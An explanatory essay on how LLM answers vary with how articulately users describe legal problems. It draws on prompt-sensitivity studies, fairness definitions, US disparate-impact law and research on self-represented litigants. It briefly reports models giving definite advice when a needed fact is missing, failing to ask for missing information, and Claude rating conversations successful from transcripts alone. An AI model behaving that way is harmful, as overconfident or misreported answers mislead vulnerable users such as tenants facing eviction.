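# Unequal AI Answers for Less Articulate Users

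## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Large language models are AI systems that produce text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Many people describe a legal, medical or benefits problem to a chatbot and act on its answer. An AI system is a decision aid when a person or an institution uses its answer to decide what to do in a particular case. The answer depends on both the facts of the problem and how someone words them, so two people with the same problem can get different advice.

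Articulation means how fully, clearly and relevantly a person describes a problem. An articulation gap exists if articulate users get better answers on average than less articulate users with the same underlying facts. Such a gap would most harm people who go to court without a lawyer, because they have to turn their problem into a legal question themselves.

### Two tenants

Suppose two tenants have identical problems. The heating failed, the tenant told the landlord in writing, the landlord did nothing, the tenant withheld the rent, and an eviction notice arrived. Suppose also that both live in the same state, that the decision aid already has that information, and that the state's law treats a lack of heating as a defence to eviction only if the tenant gave written notice before withholding rent. (Rules on this vary between states; the example simply fixes one.)

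Tenant A writes:

> My apartment has had no heating since November 3. I told my landlord in writing on November 10 and kept a copy of the letter. He made no repairs, so I withheld the December rent. On December 8 I received an eviction notice for non-payment. What defences do I have, and what deadlines do I need to meet?

Tenant B writes:

> landlord is evicting me becuase i didnt pay rent, heats been out for weeks. how long do i have befor i have to leave

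Tenant A's message contains everything a good answer needs. Tenant B could get an accurate, polite reply that directly addresses the message but only gives a timetable for moving out, even though Tenant B had a legal ground to stay.

The messages differ in several respects at once. Changing one thing at a time pulls them apart.

**Missing or buried facts.** Tenant B's question is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out a fact on which the right answer depends. That fact is the letter to the landlord, and correcting Tenant B's spelling would not supply it. A fact can also be buried, as it would be if Tenant B had mentioned the letter halfway through two pages about the landlord's behaviour. This usually happens because people without legal training do not know which facts are legally relevant. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that picking those facts out of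 a messy story is a separate skill from applying the law to them. Legal benchmarks, the standard test sets for models, supply facts that an expert has already sorted. A high score therefore shows how well a model serves somebody like Tenant A, but not how useful it is to Tenant B.

**Framing** is the stance, assumption or goal built into a question. It comes from what people believe about the law or about their own chances. If Tenant B gave all of Tenant A's facts but still closed with "How long do I have before I have to leave?", Tenant B would still be taking the eviction for granted and asking for a date.

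**Surface style.** Surface style covers spelling, grammar, tone, dialect and fluency. It reflects schooling, a second language, a disability, a phone keyboard or hurry. If every fifth word of Tenant A's message were misspelled, the facts and the question would stay the same, so both versions should get the same answer.

Because the causes differ, a remedy for one difference may do nothing for another. Asking Tenant B "did you tell the landlord in writing?" can bring out the missing detail about the letter, which a spelling corrector cannot do. Even after asking, a model might still answer only the question about moving out.

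Real requests for advice vary in much the same way. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Baek, Lee and Shin, 2026) analysed 16,447 opening messages, drawn from three public collections of conversations, in which people asked a chatbot to help them decide something. How people asked varied largely independently of the topic, including how specific they were, how densely they packed in information, and how much they said about their own situation. In the largest collection, about one message in six was long but carried little information, and those messages drew shorter, vaguer replies that did not ask the user a question. Chat logs do not show what each person needed, so this association does not prove that the wording caused the weaker replies. It does suggest that brevity is not Tenant B's main handicap, since a long message can be just as uninformative.

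### Why the answer depends on wording at all

A language model splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers. It uses all of these numbers to calculate the probability of every possible next token, adds one token to the reply, and repeats the calculation. No separate step extracts the legal problem and discards the wording. A misspelled word usually splits into different tokens from the correct spelling, so the calculation starts from different numbers. If a message ends by asking about defences, the reply is likely to discuss defences, whereas if it ends by asking "how long", the reply is likely to give a number of days. Training pushes the model towards similar replies for similar meanings but does not guarantee them.

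A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) defines prompt sensitivity as a substantial change in a model's behaviour when the wording, order or format of the prompt changes but the task stays equivalent. If x is a question and T rewrites it without changing its meaning, a reliable model f should satisfy f(x) = f(T(x)). Prompt sensitivity means that this equality fails. The survey distinguishes this from a wider problem, in which the request itself is incomplete, implicit or ambiguous.

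Tenant B's spelling is a matter of prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. The missing information about the letter belongs to the wider problem, because it makes the two tenants' requests different, and a model that responds to them differently is not malfunctioning. Framing falls between the two, because Tenant B literally asks a different question from Tenant A but needs the same information.

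Replies also vary by chance. Chatbots usually choose each token with some randomness, so the same message sent twice can get two different replies. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put each of 270 questions about security and privacy to several models ten times, with identical wording. By its measure, GPT 5.5 answered 97.0% of the questions consistently, Gemini 3.1 94.4% and Claude 4.7 92.2%. Researchers testing the effect of wording have to rule out this random variation before they attribute a difference in replies to the wording.

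### How sensitive recent models are

Early studies found that changes to a prompt can have large effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed one model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points by altering only the prompt's formatting. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found that rewording the instructions changed both the scores and the ranking of the 20 models they tested, across 6.5 million test instances.

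Some of that large variation came from the scoring. Many older tests searched the model's reply for an exact string, or compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each permitted answer, so a correct reply in an unexpected form counted as wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 differently worded instruction templates and scored the results in two ways. On a science test called ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the old scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Sclar and colleagues' main results rely on probability ranking, and Mizrahi and colleagues scored part of theirs by exact matching, so the objection applies to both.

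It does not explain away the whole effect. Hua and colleagues also had people grade replies to 300 questions. The verdict was the same across all 12 templates for 73% of the questions, but for the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, only 52% of verdicts stayed the same. The templates reworded only the instructions around a question, so the test is quite different from two tenants describing their own lives.

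In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions themselves. They tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, switched off the randomness in the replies, and filtered out rewordings that changed the meaning. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five points, but results on individual questions changed more often than the averages suggest. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of one set of factual questions correctly in their original wording and 38.4% when its most common answer across rewordings was counted. The two results differed for about 14% of those questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Across all the models, the share of questions with such a mismatch reached 23%. Imperfect rewordings may explain a little of this, but human checkers agreed that the pairs asked the same thing in 92 to 98% of cases,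 so they can't account for the larger figures.

An articulation gap exists only if people who write like Tenant B get worse answers more often than people who write like Tenant A. Rewording that helps one question as often as it hurts another does not by itself create a gap, because both tenants then have the same chance of a worse answer.

Damaged spelling and spacing come closer to that pattern, because they mostly lower accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos, deleted words, odd spacing and paraphrases to six multiple-choice tests. The figures below show the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each type.

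| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |

The same researchers worked out how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. They marked each answer Y as 1 if correct and 0 if not, and split the total variance in two:

Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

V(item) reflects that some questions are harder than others in every wording. V(prompt) is the average variance within a single question as its wording changes. A question adds nothing to V(prompt) if the model gets it right in every wording or wrong in every wording, and it adds the most if the model gets it right in half of them. V(prompt) was about half of the total for most of the freely downloadable models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so these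 shares include some chance variation and are upper limits.

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but the evidence conflicts on whether this helps. Faghih and colleagues found that it made the Qwen 3 models more consistent and more accurate. For Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues found that it reduced the average loss from word-level damage only slightly, from 2.79 points to 2.38. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite effect for GPT-5.4, which lost 14.7 points under simulated keyboard slips in its thinking mode, the largest such loss among the leading systems compared. That result comes from samples of only 100 questions, so it gives reason to doubt that reasoning solves the problem but is weak evidence that reasoning causes it. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, and it is unclear how far the figures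 apply to them.

### Aids that advise and aids that screen

In the example, each tenant asks for advice and reads the reply. An institution can also use a model as a decision aid. A legal aid office with more requests than lawyers might have a model read every message and rank it by urgency or legal merit, and a benefits agency might use one to sort applications for closer review. The people who wrote those messages and applications get no answer from the model, but the institution's decisions still affect them.

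Wording matters in both settings, but mistakes are easier to correct in advising than in screening. If an advising aid gives Tenant B a timetable for moving out, Tenant B can object, add a detail or ask something else, and the aid can prompt Tenant B for details of the letter. A screening aid may process the message only once. If it ranks Tenant B's request as a simple case of unpaid rent, Tenant B may never learn that a model was involved, let alone which missing sentence determined the ranking.

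Screening also puts people in competition with each other. Good advice to Tenant A takes nothing from Tenant B, but putting Tenant A near the top of a legal aid office's list leaves one fewer place there for Tenant B. A small difference in how a model scores their messages can then determine which of them gets a lawyer.

### People who go to court without a lawyer

A pro se, or self-represented, litigant is a person who takes part in a court case without a lawyer. How common such litigants are in the United States depends heavily on the court and the counting method.

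Between 2000 and 2019, 27% of federal civil cases had at least one pro se party, meaning a party without a lawyer, according to a figure from the courts' Administrative Office cited by Lou and Shin. That total includes cases brought by prisoners, who often sue without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, exclude those cases and put the long-run average at 11%. *The New Pro Se*, which also excludes them, gives 11.33% for plaintiffs without a lawyer before generative AI came into wide use. Both works report a marked rise since then.

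State courts handle most civil cases, including evictions, and self-representation is normal there. The National Center for State Courts (2015) examined 925,344 non-family civil cases that 152 courts closed between July 2012 and June 2013. In 76% of them, at least one party, usually the defendant, had no lawyer. The courts were in ten urban counties and handled about 5% of the country's state civil caseload, so the figure comes from a large sample, not a national count. Lou and Shin apply roughly the same proportion to all of the roughly twenty million civil cases filed in state courts each year, an estimate the sample was not designed to support.

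The share of cases in which someone lacks a lawyer also does not show which side lacks one. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026) reports the two sides separately for cases filed in the year to June 2026, although these figures postdate the arrival of generative AI and so cannot serve as a baseline. In county civil cases, which are mostly debt collection but include evictions, 17% of the parties who brought the case had no lawyer, compared with 96% of those who had to respond. Some responding parties may have hired a lawyer after the count in late July, and the figures omit Denver's county court, but neither could close a gap that large. In family cases, by contrast, 76% of the people who filed and 74% of those who responded had no lawyer, so in most of these cases neither side had professional help in putting its case into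 words.

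## When a difference in answers counts as unequal treatment

Because rewording can help and harm everyone equally often, sensitivity to wording produces inequality between groups only if four things are true together:

1. Answer quality varies with wording when the facts stay the same.
2. Wording varies with education, first language or legal knowledge.
3. The wordings that articulate people tend to use get better answers on average.
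4. Later conversation does not repair the difference.

### Measuring the gap

Take a fixed set of facts x, such as the problem that the two tenants share. Let w be one way of wording it, and let q(x, w) be the average quality of the answers that this wording gets, from 0 to 1. Quality here means how well an answer serves a person with facts x, so whoever grades it has to know all the facts, including any that the message left out. Let P_A(w | x) be the share of people in group A who would use wording w for this problem, and P_B(w | x) the same share for group B. The articulation gap is group A's mean quality minus group B's:

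Gap(x) = Σ_w P_A(w | x) q(x, w) − Σ_w P_B(w | x) q(x, w)

Σ_w means a sum over all the wordings. Suppose there are only two wordings, and the first gets answers of quality 0.9 and the second 0.7. Group A uses the first wording 80% of the time, and group B uses it 30% of the time.

Group A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86

Group B: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76

With two wordings, the formula for the gap reduces to how much more often group A uses the better wording, multiplied by how much better the answers to that wording are: (0.8 − 0.3) × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.10. If both groups used the better wording equally often, the gap would be zero, even though the model would be just as sensitive to wording. A remedy can therefore help people word their problems better or make the model's answers depend less on wording.

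A comparison has to keep the facts of the request fixed, because people who write differently also bring different problems. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sampled about a million Claude conversations from November 2025. It had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand each user's messages, and judge whether each conversation succeeded. Requests about managing everyday life averaged 9.1 years of schooling and a 78% success rate, while software requests averaged 13.8 years and 61%. The everyday tasks were probably easier, so their higher success rate doesn't show that people who write plainly get better answers.

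Quality can refer to the first answer or to the advice a person has by the end of the conversation. Suppose everyone who starts with the worse wording recovers half of the lost quality through follow-up questions. Their advice reaches 0.8, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05. But following up also takes articulation. If people in group A recover all of the lost quality and people in group B recover none, group A's mean rises to 0.90 while group B's stays at 0.76, which widens the gap to 0.14.

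### How far the evidence meets the conditions

Researchers can test whether fluent wording gets better answers by changing a prompt's fluency while keeping the request the same. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) did this with 190,911 variants of real English prompts and 34 freely downloadable models. The least fluent prompts got substantially worse responses than the most fluent ones. The models did not copy users' misspellings, but their replies resembled the prompts in vocabulary and rhetorical quality. All the prompts concerned writing tasks, where a weak style directly makes the response worse. The effect may be smaller for advice about an eviction, which can be plainly written and still complete.

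Wording varies with social position, although not always in the expected direction. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in the United States and Britain and collected 6,482 prompts they had sent to chatbots. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder. Prompts averaged 27.0 words in the lowest group, 22.3 in the middle and 18.4 in the highest, and the highest group also used slightly more abstract language. The researchers suggest that a wider vocabulary lets people say more in fewer words, but they found no significant difference in vocabulary diversity between the groups. Differences in what people used chatbots for could also explain the difference in length, since the survey did not give everyone the same problem to describe. It also did not measure the quality of the answers, so it provides no evidence that wording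 gives anyone an advantage.

Evidence that groups get different answers is easy to mistake for evidence of a gap. Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, model the process much as the formula above does: a person from group g words a task t as a prompt X, and the model responds to X with an output Ŷ. Their measure of subgroup sensitivity is the entropy H(Ŷ | X, t, g), which is the uncertainty that remains about the output once the prompt is known. To compare two groups, they calculate a distance between the groups' output distributions:

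D = d(P(Ŷ | t, g), P(Ŷ | t, g′))

A distance between two groups' answers is never negative, so it can show that the answers differ but not which group gets the better ones. Determining which answers are better requires a measure of quality.

In their own experiment, one model rewrote questions about people's incomes as if a white woman, a white man, a Black woman or a Black man were asking, and a second model answered them. Accuracy was 70% for both white groups, 60% for Black women and 75% for Black men, so the largest gap was between the two Black groups. Because a model invented the four styles, the result is weak evidence of how real people in those groups write or what answers they get.

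The evidence on whether later conversation repairs the difference is even weaker. In Anthropic's sample, Claude judged 67% of conversations on the company's chat service successful, compared with 49% of single exchanges from software that calls Claude directly. Anthropic suggests that the chance to clarify and correct may be part of the reason, but the two sets contain very different tasks. Claude also judged success from the transcript, without independent knowledge of what the user needed. If Tenant B asked how long there was before moving out and received an accurate date, Claude could easily count that conversation as a success.

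Some people also get more out of a conversation than others. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate. Their choice of tasks and their country did not explain the difference. They may have learned to ask better, or the earliest users may have been more skilled to begin with. Either way, conversation could widen a gap between users. Screening aids may not allow any follow-up conversation.

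### Similar facts or similar text

Equal group averages can hide arbitrary treatment of individuals. If half of each group in the example used the worse wording, both groups would average 0.80, but half the people would get a worse answer for a reason unrelated to their case. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed a standard that researchers now call individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar with respect to a task get similar results.

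The definition has three parts. A decision rule M assigns each person a probability distribution over possible outcomes. A metric d(u, v) states how different two people u and v are for the purposes of the task, with 0 meaning identical. A second distance, D, states how different two distributions are. The rule is fair if, for every pair of people:

D(M(u), M(v)) ≤ d(u, v)

One choice for D is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all outcomes. Suppose a decision aid mentions the defence based on the broken heating in 90% of its replies to Tenant A and 30% of its replies to Tenant B. The two outcomes, mentioning the defence and not mentioning it, each differ in probability by 0.6, so D = ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6.

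Whether 0.6 is too much depends on the metric used to compare the tenants. Their facts are identical, so a metric based on facts gives d = 0, and any difference in their answers is unfair. A metric based on text would put them far apart. If it put them at 0.7, the aid would pass, because the difference in answers would be smaller than the distance between the tenants.

Dwork and colleagues do not specify a metric. Ideally, they say, it would reflect the truth about who is similar. Otherwise, it should be society's best available approximation, made public and open to revision. A regulator might impose the metric, or a civil rights group might propose it. They describe justifying such a metric as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that people who count as similar in one context may not in another.

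For legal advice, the best candidate for a measure of similarity is how closely the legally relevant facts match. Two messages that differ only in spelling then have a distance of zero. If Tenant B had never written to the landlord, the tenants' legal positions would differ and they should get different advice. The example is harder because Tenant B did write to the landlord but didn't mention it. The aid has only the text, which doesn't show that the tenants are alike. It can still come close to treating them alike by asking whether Tenant B wrote to the landlord, or by explaining that written notice would provide a defence.

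An aid that gave everyone the same distribution of answers for the same facts would have no articulation gap, but it would not necessarily be a good aid. Dwork and colleagues note that a rule that treats everybody identically always satisfies their condition for individual fairness, so an aid that sent every tenant the same leaflet would be fair in this sense. They therefore combine the condition with a measure of loss and look for the most useful rule among the fair ones. They also proved that individual fairness guarantees equal average results for two groups only when the groups are close together under the metric, so groups with genuinely different cases can get different results.

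### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as rejecting a job applicant because of race. According to Mondaq, disparate impact arises when a neutral practice, such as a credit check or an aptitude test, disproportionately harms a protected group. The Supreme Court developed the disparate impact doctrine for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The America First Policy Institute's *Restoring Equal Treatment Under the Law*, which opposes the doctrine, summarises the ruling as holding that such a practice can be unlawful unless the employer shows that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

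An articulation gap resembles disparate impact, because the same model answers everyone and nobody has instructed it to give worse advice to people with little schooling. Zhong and colleagues describe a large distance between two groups' answers as a sign of disparate treatment, but in law disparate treatment requires intent. The resemblance to disparate impact is also limited, because discrimination laws protect characteristics such as race and national origin, not writing ability. A gap would matter under these laws only if it disproportionately harmed people who share a protected characteristic.

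The federal government has also been abandoning the disparate-impact doctrine. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers programmes that receive federal money, which can include legal aid offices and benefits agencies. The Supreme Court has held that Title VI itself does not support disparate-impact claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?*. Federal agencies had still applied the standard through their own regulations. The Justice Department removed it from its regulations on 10 December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025). The Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*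 (2026) describes a similar rule from the health department. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful under Title VI.

The doctrine still applies to employment under Title VII of the same act, but it is under pressure. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised that a practice can create disparate-impact liability only if it is irrational or arbitrary and has no plausible connection to the job. The office also called the existing federal guidelines unconstitutional. Djuric (2026) explains in *DOJ concludes disparate-impact liability guidelines under Title VII are unconstitutional* that the opinion is not binding and does not shield employers from liability. A proposal to withdraw the guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

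States can take their own approach. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care. The Supreme Court may soon change the rules again. PRRAC (2026), a civil rights policy organisation, reports that on 19 October the Court took up a dispute over school admissions in Maryland. It will decide whether people who challenge a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must show that their group did worse overall, relative to its share of applicants. The case rests on the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, so its effect on claims under the civil rights statutes is uncertain.

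For now, a person who received worse advice because of how they wrote would have little prospect of a federal disparate-impact claim against a federally funded office. The doctrine's reasoning is still useful for judging a decision aid. The test is whether a difference serves a legitimate purpose and whether an alternative would work as well with less disparity. Giving different advice because the facts differ serves such a purpose, but changing it because of a misspelling does not.

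### Whether a vague question deserves a vague answer

One could defend the aid's thinner answer to Tenant B by saying that B gave less information and asked a narrower question. This defence has no force where the stated facts and the question are the same and only the spelling differs. It is much stronger where information is missing, because a model cannot apply a rule to a letter the tenant has not mentioned.

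Baek and colleagues describe the length and detail of replies without scoring them, because a short reply to a vague message may be right. They make one exception. When a request lacks necessary information, they think the model should ask for it, and the models in their data did so unevenly.

| Type of opening message | Reply gave a direct answer | Reply asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 67% | 6.7% |
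| Short, vague and personal | 44% | 11.9% |
| Long, with little information | 19% | 8.1% |

Both kinds of vague message lacked detail, but only the short, personal ones clearly drew more questions. After the researchers controlled for topic, model, source and length, the long ones drew questions at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the typical rate. Missing information therefore does not fully explain the weaker replies, and how the message is written also seems to matter. The chat logs exclude health questions, and the pattern in them is only an association.

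The disagreement is partly about what makes an answer good. Tenant B's timetable for moving out is a good answer if it only has to fit the message, which leaves no gap to explain, but a poor one if it has to help with the tenant's problem. The second standard suits a decision aid better, because people act on its advice in their actual circumstances. By that standard the shortfall is real, though the model is not necessarily to blame for every case.

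### Whether human advisers do any better

Lawyers, doctors and benefits clerks probably also give better help to people who explain themselves well. If so, it seems unfair to hold a chatbot to a higher standard.

How much this gap in answers matters depends on what the AI replaces. If a benefits agency replaces its clerks with a model, the model's gap should be compared with the clerks' gap, measured on the same cases in the same wordings. A clerk can look through a person's papers or notice that they have misunderstood a question, though a clerk with a long queue may do neither. The comparison with clerks doesn't apply to someone who would otherwise have had no adviser.

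A person whom one clerk misunderstands may have better luck with another. If many offices use the same model, the same wording can fail in all of them. However, a model is much easier to test and correct than the staff of a thousand advice offices. Researchers can put one case to it in a hundred wordings, and its developer can then change it for every user at once. The comparison with human staff may partly excuse a gap in a model's answers, but it is a poor reason to leave a gap that developers can fix.

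### Equality or no aid as the baseline

An AI that helps some users more than others may still leave everyone better off than having no AI. The table extends the earlier example with invented figures for how well people would do on their own.

| Situation | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Present aid | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Aid that gives every wording the worse answer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
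| Aid that gives every wording the better answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The present aid doubles the gap, but group B gains 0.21 from it. Withdrawing the aid to narrow the gap would therefore hurt the group that equality was meant to help. Making every answer as bad as the worst would remove the gap, but both groups would be worse off than with the present aid. Anyone who cares only about the size of the gap would have to prefer that outcome, which is a good reason to consider the quality of the answers as well.

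Comparing the aid with no aid helps in deciding whether to offer it, while comparing the groups with each other helps in deciding whether to improve it, and for whom. An aid can be worth offering and still be unfair if its developer could bring group B up to 0.90 at reasonable cost but does not.

The argument also assumes that the aid helps group B, which needs to be tested in trials of AI assistance. Bad advice can be worse than none. If a chatbot confidently gives Tenant B a timetable for moving out, Tenant B might pack and leave when they might otherwise have called a legal aid office or turned up in court.

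Even good advice can leave a person worse off when somebody else gets better advice. In an eviction case, the landlord can use the same AI tool as the tenant. If it improves the landlord's papers more than the tenant's, the tenant may go to court better prepared than before but less likely to win.

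## Facts that people without legal training leave out or bury

In an eviction case, the landlord and the tenant each have to show that the facts fit a legal rule. Lawyers know which facts a rule requires and listen for them in a client's story. People without legal training tend to describe events in the order they happened and leave someone else to find the rule. Researchers studied this habit in courtrooms long before chatbots existed, and their findings suggest what people are likely to tell a chatbot when they ask for legal help.

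### How people describe disputes in small claims courts

Small claims courts use simplified procedures, and most people appear in them without a lawyer. *Litigant Satisfaction Versus Legal Adequacy in Small Claims Court Narratives* (O'Barr and Conley, 1985) draws on recordings of 55 cases in Durham, North Carolina, and Denver, Colorado. The courts hardly ever enforced the rules of evidence, so people could talk much as they would to a friend. Magistrates typically began by asking why the person had brought the case. Everyone answered with a story, usually in chronological order, and many never gave a legal reason.

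O'Barr and Conley call such accounts inductive, because the speaker sets out facts and expects the listener to draw the conclusion. Lawyers and judges are used to a deductive account, which starts with a claim about who is responsible and why, and then offers evidence for it.

One man sued a dry cleaner and a clothes shop because a new suit came back damaged from its first cleaning. He showed the magistrate the suit and the laundry ticket, and he acted out his conversations with the cleaner's staff, but he never said who was at fault. The cleaner had a report in which an expert blamed the fabric. The shop blamed the manufacturer, which the man had not sued. The magistrate accepted both explanations and sent him away without compensation while the shop sought a refund from the manufacturer. O'Barr and Conley thought he had a valid warranty claim against the shop, whoever had made the faulty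 cloth. They also thought a lawyer would have added no facts and might have cut some, but would have organised the rest around a theory of who was responsible.

A woman who sued a garage over a rebuilt car engine left out facts that her claim needed. She described the oil leaks, the money she had spent and the damage to her transmission and her livelihood, but said almost nothing about the agreement. A friend had paid for the engine, and she never explained what the garage owed her or how it had failed to provide it. The garage owner talked mainly about the agreement and produced a form contract that limited his liability. The magistrate accepted his version without question. The woman got back the price of the engine, which the owner had apparently been willing to refund all along, but nothing for her other losses.

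The two sides in that case roughly match a contrast that Conley and O'Barr later drew in *Rules versus Relationships* (1990). Some people describe a dispute as the breach of a specific rule and ask for a concrete legal remedy. Others describe a relationship that has gone wrong and want the court to respond to their personal and social needs.

The courts in the 1985 study found accounts based on rules easier to deal with. In Denver, the parents of a teenager who had damaged someone's car wanted to discuss whether they should be held responsible for a son who did not obey them. The small claims judge said he could not decide that. He asked whether their son had caused the collision and whether they disputed the cost, and then ruled against them.

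An account based on a relationship could still succeed if the referee asked about the legally relevant facts. The owner of a brass bed complained that a moving company had scratched it, and he judged the company largely by how reasonably it had behaved afterwards. He seemed almost to accept that it could have escaped responsibility by ignoring his complaint. But the referee, a lawyer, had already asked him specific questions based on the law of bailment, under which a business that takes charge of someone's property for a fee is liable if it returns the property damaged. The bed's owner won compensation. O'Barr and Conley doubt that he would have done any better than the man with the suit if he had relied on his own story.

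These cases are illustrations, and O'Barr and Conley did not have enough data to test whether one style of account wins more often. The suit and bed cases also went to officials with different training, since Colorado's referees had to be lawyers and most of North Carolina's magistrates were not. The researchers also could not say whether the ability to give a legally adequate account varies with race, sex or other characteristics, although they thought this was perhaps the most significant policy question their work raised.

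People have ordinary reasons for leaving such facts out. In everyday conversation, someone who mentions a problem often doesn't say who caused it, and the listener asks. In an example O'Barr and Conley take from earlier research by Anita Pomerantz, a speaker says his car blew up, and the other person asks what he did to it. People in the small claims courts also said things like "The tools got stolen", but the magistrates only sometimes asked the follow-up question.

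In *Lay Expectations of the Civil Justice System*, O'Barr and Conley interviewed plaintiffs when they filed their cases and found that many misunderstood what a court could do and what they had to prove. Someone who doesn't know that a claim depends on a particular fact has little reason to mention it. A written form can make this worse, because nobody is there to ask about missing facts. One Colorado plaintiff's entire explanation for a $500 claim was "payment of phone bill".

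### How lay people and lawyers write up the same dispute

A fair test of how legal training affects people's accounts of a dispute gives lay people and lawyers the same dispute, since accounts of different disputes may differ for other reasons. In *Tighten, Cull and Focus* (2022), Bridgette Toy-Cronin and colleagues asked lay people and lawyers to explain the same legal problem through a mock online court portal. Retired judges then assessed some of the claims without knowing who had written them.

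The lay claims were worse overall. Lay people were less good at reporting legally important details, and they were confused about corporate responsibility. Some included an important detail but gave it no clear purpose or worded it in a way that confused the reader, which can bury a fact even in a short text.

Legal training improves the average account, but some lay people wrote very good claims and some lawyers wrote poor ones. A few lawyers made the claim so complicated that it would have cost too much to pursue. A small Chinese experiment in *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar average difference. Lay students writing up cases from memory included 68.1% of the key details, compared with 86.6% for law students.

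In both experiments, people described a problem that researchers had given them. Someone in a real dispute knows far more about it, including details of phone calls and insults, so they have more irrelevant material to sort through. They may also be frightened or angry. But they have more reason to take care and may have letters and receipts to work from. The experiments can't show which of these effects is stronger.

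Real court filings suggest that the problem is common outside the laboratory. *Assistance to Pro Se Litigants in U.S. District Courts* (Stienstra, Bataillon and Cantone, 2011) reports a 2010 survey of the clerks and chief judges of the 94 federal trial courts, conducted for the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the US federal courts. Ninety clerks' offices and 61 chief judges replied. The table shows how many of the judges who answered each question saw the problem in most or all pro se cases, and how many saw it occasionally.

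| Problem | Most or all cases | Occasional case |
|---|---|---|
| Filings that are unnecessary, illegible or impossible to understand | 70% | 28% |
| Not knowing about legal decisions or other information that would help | 58% | 38% |
| Not understanding the legal consequences of what they do or fail to do | 53% | 40% |
| Incomplete filings | 49% | 42% |

These are percentages of judges, so they do not mean that 49% of filings were incomplete. The judges estimated from experience, their answers covered both prisoners' cases and others, and the survey had no comparable question about lawyers' filings. The first row also combines unnecessary filings with unreadable ones.

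Of the 48 judges who named special problems in cases brought by people outside prison, 17 mentioned difficulty working out what the case was about. Their examples included a good point hidden in a mass of documents and a failure to name the right defendant. When the judges listed their main concerns about pro se litigants, the most common category was poor filings, which included the risk of missing a claim with merit.

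It is unclear how often that happens. Only 3% of the judges said most or all pro se cases contained a potentially meritorious claim, while 63% said the occasional case did. If they are right, many of these cases would fail however well someone presented them. But the judges assessed merit from the same filings they found hard to understand, so they may have missed some good claims.

Courts already make some allowance for how people write. In cases brought by people outside prison, 85% of the judges surveyed said they interpreted filings generously, 82% accepted letters in place of formal documents, and 61% took a more active part than they would if both sides had lawyers. An AI model that advises people before they file has to read their story just as generously to find the legal claim in it.

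### Why legal benchmarks can overstate the help that lay users get

Legal benchmarks don't test how well a model sorts the facts of a case, because experts have already sorted them. Lou and Shin therefore describe a benchmark score as an upper bound on a model's performance. The lower bound is its performance on accounts written by people without lawyers, which no legal benchmark they knew of measured.

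Lawyers' and lay people's accounts are more accurately described as two overlapping ranges of quality, and the benchmarks test only material near the top. The mock court experiment found good and bad claims in both groups, so the word "bound" is too strict if it suggests that every lawyer's account gets better results than every lay person's.

Lou and Shin also warn that the gap could widen as models improve. In a hypothetical example, a new model raises the quality of answers from 0.80 to 0.90 for well-prepared accounts, but only from 0.60 to 0.65 for lay ones. Lay users are better off, but the gap has grown from 0.20 to 0.25, and a benchmark with only well-prepared accounts would show the improvement but not the gap. Lou and Shin think that answers to lay accounts could even get worse. They cite a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which training models to reason made them 24%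 worse on average at declining to answer questions that had no proper answer. A model with that tendency may give definite legal advice even when a necessary fact is missing.

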